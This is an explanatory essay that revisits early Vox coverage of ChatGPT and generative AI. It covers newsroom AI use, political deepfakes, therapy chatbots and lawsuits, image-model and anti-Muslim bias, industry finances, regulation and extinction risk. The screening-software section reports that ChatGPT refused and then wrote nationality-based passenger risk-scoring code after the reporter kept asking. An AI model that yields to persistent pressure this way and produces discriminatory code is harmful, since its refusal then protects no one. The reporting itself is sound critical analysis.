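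Newspapers now use AI to draft articles. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector over 186,000 articles that about 1,500 papers published online in summer 2025. It classified roughly 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers and on subjects such as weather. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Heilweil had told Bharara that automated drafting would raise questions about authorship and authenticity, and most of these papers seem to have avoided those questions by not telling readers. The study can't show whether reporters spent the time they saved on reporting, so her optimistic version remains untested.

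The other half of her distinction has weakened. ChatGPT couldn't search the web in 2022, but current systems can, and they can read far more documents than a reporter has time for. In 2024, New York Times journalists used AI to help search hundreds of hours of leaked recordings from a group of election activists. AI helped find news that wasn't on the internet, but somebody first had to leak the recordings, and a reporter had to judge what mattered in them. Reporters also still have to get frightened officials to talk.

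### Fake news, by accident and on purpose

Heilweil also wrote that text which sounds right and isn't raises fears of fake news. This runs together two problems with different remedies.

One is accidental error. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books didn't exist. A freelancer had used AI to compile it for a syndicated supplement, and nobody checked the titles. The list wasn't meant to deceive readers, and a more accurate model or checking the titles against a library catalogue would have prevented the error.

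The other is deliberate deception, which a more accurate model does little to prevent. Someone who wants a false story can ask for one, and a better model will make it more convincing. The main safeguards are the model's refusals, disclosure rules and other people's ability to trace where a story came from.

Political campaigns quickly took up the technology for advertising. Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) that spending on these ads for the US midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That puts 2024 spending at about $60,000 or less, so the multiple is large partly because 2024 spending was so low. About 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

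Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate, so most of that money didn't necessarily pay for lies. Replacing stock footage is about as deceptive as hiring an actor to play a worried farmer, but the monologue puts words in a real person's mouth. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent didn't disclose it. The true share may be higher, since undisclosed AI is harder to spot. These figures don't measure how many voters believed the ads.

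Heilweil told Bharara to expect much more AI-produced material in what people read and look at. She was right, though her worry about inaccurate text applies much better to the reading list than to the Senate candidate.

### Who hears you, and who pays if the advice is bad

Bharara suggested that young people might prefer an AI therapist because it would feel more private and be available at any hour. Heilweil doubted that it would be private. She said OpenAI told users not to enter personal information and used their conversations to improve a system it hoped to profit from. She also asked who would be liable if a chatbot gave bad advice. She expected some mixture of human and machine therapy, but didn't predict whether it would work.

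There is now some evidence that it can. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 on the waiting list, on a 27-point scale.

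A difference of 3.5 points is substantial, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. People on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, and the trial can't separate the effect of what Therabot taught its users from the effect of regular attention. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety. The result is therefore encouraging for a supervised chatbot built for therapy, but it is much weaker evidence about confiding in ChatGPT.

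Heilweil's privacy question turned out to involve the courts as well as the company. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to delete. The order to keep new logs ended that September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal privilege that protects what people tell a therapist. Utah had by then restricted the sale and sharing of what users tell mental health chatbots, but the law leaves out much of what people confide in general-purpose ones.

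States have taken different approaches to bad advice. Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support, to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue.

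Without such a law, a family has to fit its claim into older rules on negligence or defective products. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The defence argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage and let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, which is often the hardest thing to prove. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had confided in ChatGPT before taking his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

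## January 2023: bias, business and regulation

*What is generative AI, and why is it suddenly everywhere?*, which Vox published in January 2023, widened Heilweil's subject from ChatGPT to generative AI as a whole. The explainer also covered Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the start-up Stability AI, and Lensa, an app that turned selfies into stylised portraits. Most of her examples of failure now involved prejudice, which she had regularly covered before, rather than false facts.

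### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of captioned web images, using a method that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) describe in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The training program compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, which greatly reduces the computation needed, and adds random noise to the grid. A neural network then takes the noisy grid and the caption and predicts the noise. Its error is ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖², where ε is the noise the program added, ε_θ is the network's prediction, z_t is the noisy grid, t is how far the noising has gone, and y is the caption in numerical form. If the noise in one cell was 0.8 and the network predicted 0.5, that cell adds 0.09 to the error. As training reduces this error over many images, the network learns what a firefighter tends to look like, because that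 helps it separate the picture from the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and the user's prompt, removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, and then expands the grid into a full-sized image.

The word "firefighter" doesn't specify a face, so the model fills one in from its training data. Much of the bias in image generators comes from details the user didn't specify.

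### Galactica and Lensa

Heilweil's main example of an AI producing plain falsehoods was Galactica, a language model for scientists that Meta had trained on data including 48 million papers. Meta released a public demo on 15 November 2022 and withdrew it two days later. Al-Sibai reported in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* that one user had asked for an article about bears in space and got the story of Bars, a Soviet bear who supposedly flew on Sputnik 2.

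Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica made things up less than other models did, but that people had expected a finished product. Her account is plausible. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after Meta withdrew Galactica and became enormously popular despite having the same weakness. OpenAI had warned users about false answers, and an invented fact does less damage in a joke than in a scientific paper.

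Lensa generated nudity that nobody had requested. In MIT Technology Review's *The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me* (2022), Melissa Heikkilä wrote that the app had turned her male colleagues into astronauts and explorers. Of her own 100 portraits, 16 were topless and another 14 put her in skimpy clothes and sexual poses, according to Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits*.

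*Avatars Gone Wild*, a summary of journalists' tests, reports that Lensa produced fewer sexualised pictures of white women than of Heikkilä, who is of Asian heritage, and fewer still when she chose the male filters. These tests were small and informal, but if changing the filter changed the result for the same woman, her selfies can't be the whole explanation, and the model must have associated women with nudity. Lensa's terms of service disallowed nudes, but this rule applied to customers and didn't prevent the model from generating them.

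Stricter moderation can create a different imbalance. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises Balestri's audits of two later systems, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content. Such rules might have stopped Lensa's nudes, but they could also block harmless requests about women.

### A chatbot that writes screening software

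A reporter for The Intercept (2022) asked ChatGPT for a program to determine which air travellers present a security risk. ChatGPT wrote code that gave each passenger a risk score and raised it for people who came from, or had visited, Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan or North Korea. In its examples, an American called John Smith who had been to Syria and Iraq scored 3, while a passenger called Ali Mohammad scored 4 for being Syrian.

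ChatGPT sometimes refused and called such a program discriminatory, but it wrote the same code when the reporter kept asking. Without a count of the refusals, the test can't show how often this happened. The request also invited a bad answer, though the reporter never mentioned nationality. Terrorists are so rare that almost nothing in a passenger's details would identify one.

Heilweil had written about this sort of software in 2020, but now anyone could get a chatbot to write it. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, told her that people might see the output as more objective because it came from a machine.

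### "Two Muslims walked into a"

In her December article, as reprinted by Portside, Heilweil noted that an earlier version of GPT "generated extremely Islamophobic content". Abid, Farooqi and Zou published the best-known measurement of this bias in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021). They gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained violent language. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", about 15 did. When they asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy for "Muslim", it produced "terrorist" or a related word 23 per cent of the time.

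The figure of 66 is probably too high as a count of Muslims committing violence. Abid and colleagues searched for keywords that included "shot", so a continuation in their appendix in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka" would count as violent. In a later replication, *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022), researchers read the continuations and found that in 27 per cent of the violent ones, the people in the prompt weren't the perpetrators. Reducing both original figures by 27 per cent would still leave a very large gap, with about 48 for Muslims and 11 for Christians.

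OpenAI then used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was less likely to produce toxic text. In the replication, the people in the prompt committed violence in about 3 per cent of continuations for Muslims and in none for Christians or Hindus. The training had mostly removed the association between violence and the word "Muslim", but *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that violent continuations became several times more common when common Muslim names replaced the word.

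ChatGPT did worse than InstructGPT even with the label, though not as badly as GPT-3 did in the 2021 test. Heilweil's sentence about an earlier version of GPT was therefore accurate, but it made the current version seem slightly better than it was.

### Firefighters, cooks and chefs

Heilweil's example of bias in Stable Diffusion was that it depicted firefighters as white men. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, had built a tool for comparing the model's pictures of different professions. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Researchers Find Stable Diffusion Amplifies Stereotypes* that the model depicted an "assertive firefighter" as a white man and a "committed janitor" as a person of color.

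One picture of a white male firefighter is weak evidence of bias. More than nine in ten American firefighters are men and most are white, so an unbiased generator would usually draw a white man too. Finding bias beyond that of the workforce requires comparing many pictures with workforce statistics.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, compared 100 generated pictures for each of ten occupations with the real US workforce. They classified 99 per cent of the pictured software developers as white, against 56 per cent of real ones. All the pictured flight attendants looked female, although women are only a slight majority in the job. The racial classification is rough, because software labelled every face white, Black or Asian by matching it to the average of photographs of people from each group.

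Bianchi and colleagues' most telling result is that the model showed most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white, even though a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white in the US. The model therefore can't have been exaggerating a real difference. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks and have more prestige, and the researchers think the model picked up an association between being white and having higher pay and prestige.

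Later models haven't improved steadily. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), researchers used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. Men appeared in 76.4 per cent of the pictures, and SDXL was slightly more skewed than the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even in historically female occupations, 57.6 per cent of the pictures showed men. Bianchi and colleagues had found only female-looking nurses and housekeepers, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model, the occupation and the wording of the prompt.

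The researchers also made a preliminary comparison with GPT-image-1, which OpenAI released in 2025. It was less biased on four of five occupations, but the effect was again small (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Whose fault it is

Companies often blame biased output on society or on the data. Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji, who both study the harms of AI systems, rejected this in a Wired article that downes.ca reproduces. They pointed out that when a model does something impressive, its makers get the credit, but when it fails, people talk as if nobody had designed it. Yet people chose the data, the training and the release date, and could have chosen differently.

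The evidence on image generators mostly supports them. OpenAI had added safeguards to DALL-E, and Bianchi and colleagues found that the generator's pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones. But when they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, DALL-E showed her listening to someone else. OpenAI had apparently fixed the bias that researchers had studied most, much as InstructGPT's training worked best on the word "Muslim". Google's choices as a builder also shaped its Gemini chatbot, which overcorrected in February 2024 by drawing Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google then suspended Gemini's pictures of people.

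One could reply that nobody can anticipate every stereotype, and Bianchi and colleagues themselves think doing so may be impossible. Birhane and Raji would answer that a product shouldn't be widely released if it isn't ready for the people it is most likely to harm. Taken strictly, this standard might have kept every chatbot of 2022 off the market, even for people who found them useful. It seems hard to dispute a weaker version, under which a company is responsible for how it handles any bias it knows about before release.

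They also objected when Sam Altman asked users to help improve ChatGPT after it produced racist and misogynist text. They called this uncompensated labor, which often falls on the people the failures hurt most.

### What free access was for

Heilweil told Bharara that users helped improve ChatGPT in return for free access, according to CAFE's transcript. She also wrote in her January explainer that these systems are expensive to run.

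Most software costs almost nothing to provide to one more user, but Altman said in December 2022 that each ChatGPT chat cost OpenAI a few cents. At 2 cents a chat, ten million chats a day would cost $73 million a year, and the bill would rise as the product became more popular. The $20 monthly subscription that OpenAI introduced in February 2023 would pay for 1,000 such chats.

Heilweil reported in both the interview and the explainer that OpenAI was forecasting $1 billion in revenue by 2024. The company took in about $3.7 billion that year, but CNBC reported in September 2024 that OpenAI also expected to lose about $5 billion.

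Anthropic's results show that a company can still lose money after its sales grow sharply. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic spent about $1.03 for each dollar of revenue, which is far closer to breaking even than OpenAI was in 2024. It had made an operating profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge. Anthropic's future spending commitments are more worrying. They total about $895 billion, or some 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

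Heilweil also cited the more than $100 million that Stability AI had raised. The company let anyone download Stable Diffusion for free, which made it hard to make money from it. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024 after reports that, despite this funding, the company was struggling to pay for computing.

She also thought Google's search business might be at risk. So far it has kept growing, with revenue rising from about $162 billion in 2022 to about $225 billion in 2025. The threat led Google to put AI answers into its search results, and the company became one of the leading developers of AI models.

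### What she said about regulation

Bharara asked whether politicians or regulators would get involved. Heilweil replied that it was "a moment for even asking what would be regulated, if anything". She mentioned privacy rules and rules requiring an AI to "reveal itself as AI", but endorsed neither. In January she wrote that regulators were still learning about the technology. She didn't call for a particular law in either text, though she had ended her 2020 explainer by urging the public to push the government to act. She also didn't name discrimination to Bharara as something to regulate, although it had been her main reason for wanting new laws in 2020.

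Her caution was reasonable for a product less than a month old, but lawmakers were further along than it suggests. Since 2019, California had required some bots to identify themselves when they tried to sell something or influence a vote. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 contained a general disclosure rule.

That rule is now law. Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake generally has to disclose it. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Disclosure helps with deception but not with bias, because labeling a picture of a white software developer doesn't change how the system depicts software developers.

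Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data.

The EU has also acted on a problem close to Lensa's. Its ban on "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lensa's case was somewhat different because its customers had uploaded pictures of themselves and hadn't asked for nudity.

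The amendment that added this ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those systems include software that screens job applicants. The rules will therefore reach the résumé screeners Heilweil was writing about in 2020 more than a year after Europeans get the right to know they are talking to a chatbot.

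In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has relied on its old power over unfair and deceptive business practices, as Nicol Turner-Lee had suggested to Heilweil in 2020. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. Using existing powers lets an agency act before Congress passes a law, but companies learn what the rules require only case by case.

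Heilweil later covered the government's own use of generative AI for FedScoop. More than a year after she wrote that regulators were still learning, federal agencies hadn't agreed on whether their employees could safely use a chatbot. *How risky is ChatGPT? Depends which federal agency you ask* (FedScoop, February 2024) drew partly on public records requests and showed that most of the large civilian agencies had issued guidance, adopted a policy or temporarily blocked such tools. The Social Security Administration had blocked ChatGPT on its devices, while the Department of Homeland Security had conditionally approved several commercial tools for its staff.

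### Cars, air conditioning and extinction

Heilweil warned in the January explainer that AI might change the world before people understood it, and compared it with cars and air conditioning. The history of those two technologies supports only part of the warning. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, helped introduce both leaded petrol and the CFC gases that air conditioners later used. CFCs were widely used before anyone knew, in 1974, that they could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. But scientists warned of poisoning from leaded petrol in 1925, and the US didn't finish banning it for cars until 1996.

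The biases in Heilweil's own examples look more like lead, in that people understood the problem well enough to measure it and the product went on sale anyway. Abid and colleagues published their results on GPT-3 almost two years before ChatGPT came out with a milder form of the same problem.

The comparison also assumes that people will still be around to correct the damage, even if a ban takes seventy years. Kelsey Piper had questioned that assumption in *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*, which Vox published in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Piper worried that developers might build systems much more capable than humans without being able to control those systems' goals, and that this could end in human extinction.

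Heilweil mentioned such dangers only in passing. In December she wrote that ChatGPT's mistakes "might be comforting" to people who feared for their jobs or thought AI could eventually threaten human safety. In January she remarked that generative AI wasn't an all-powerful super AI, at least for now. The brevity is understandable, since her readers were asking about products they could already use and a colleague had just covered extinction at length. But it left a gap in her account of OpenAI. She told Bharara that the company came out of a debate in Silicon Valley over whether AI was good or bad, but didn't say how bad some of its founders thought it could be. In February 2015, ten months before they announced OpenAI, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
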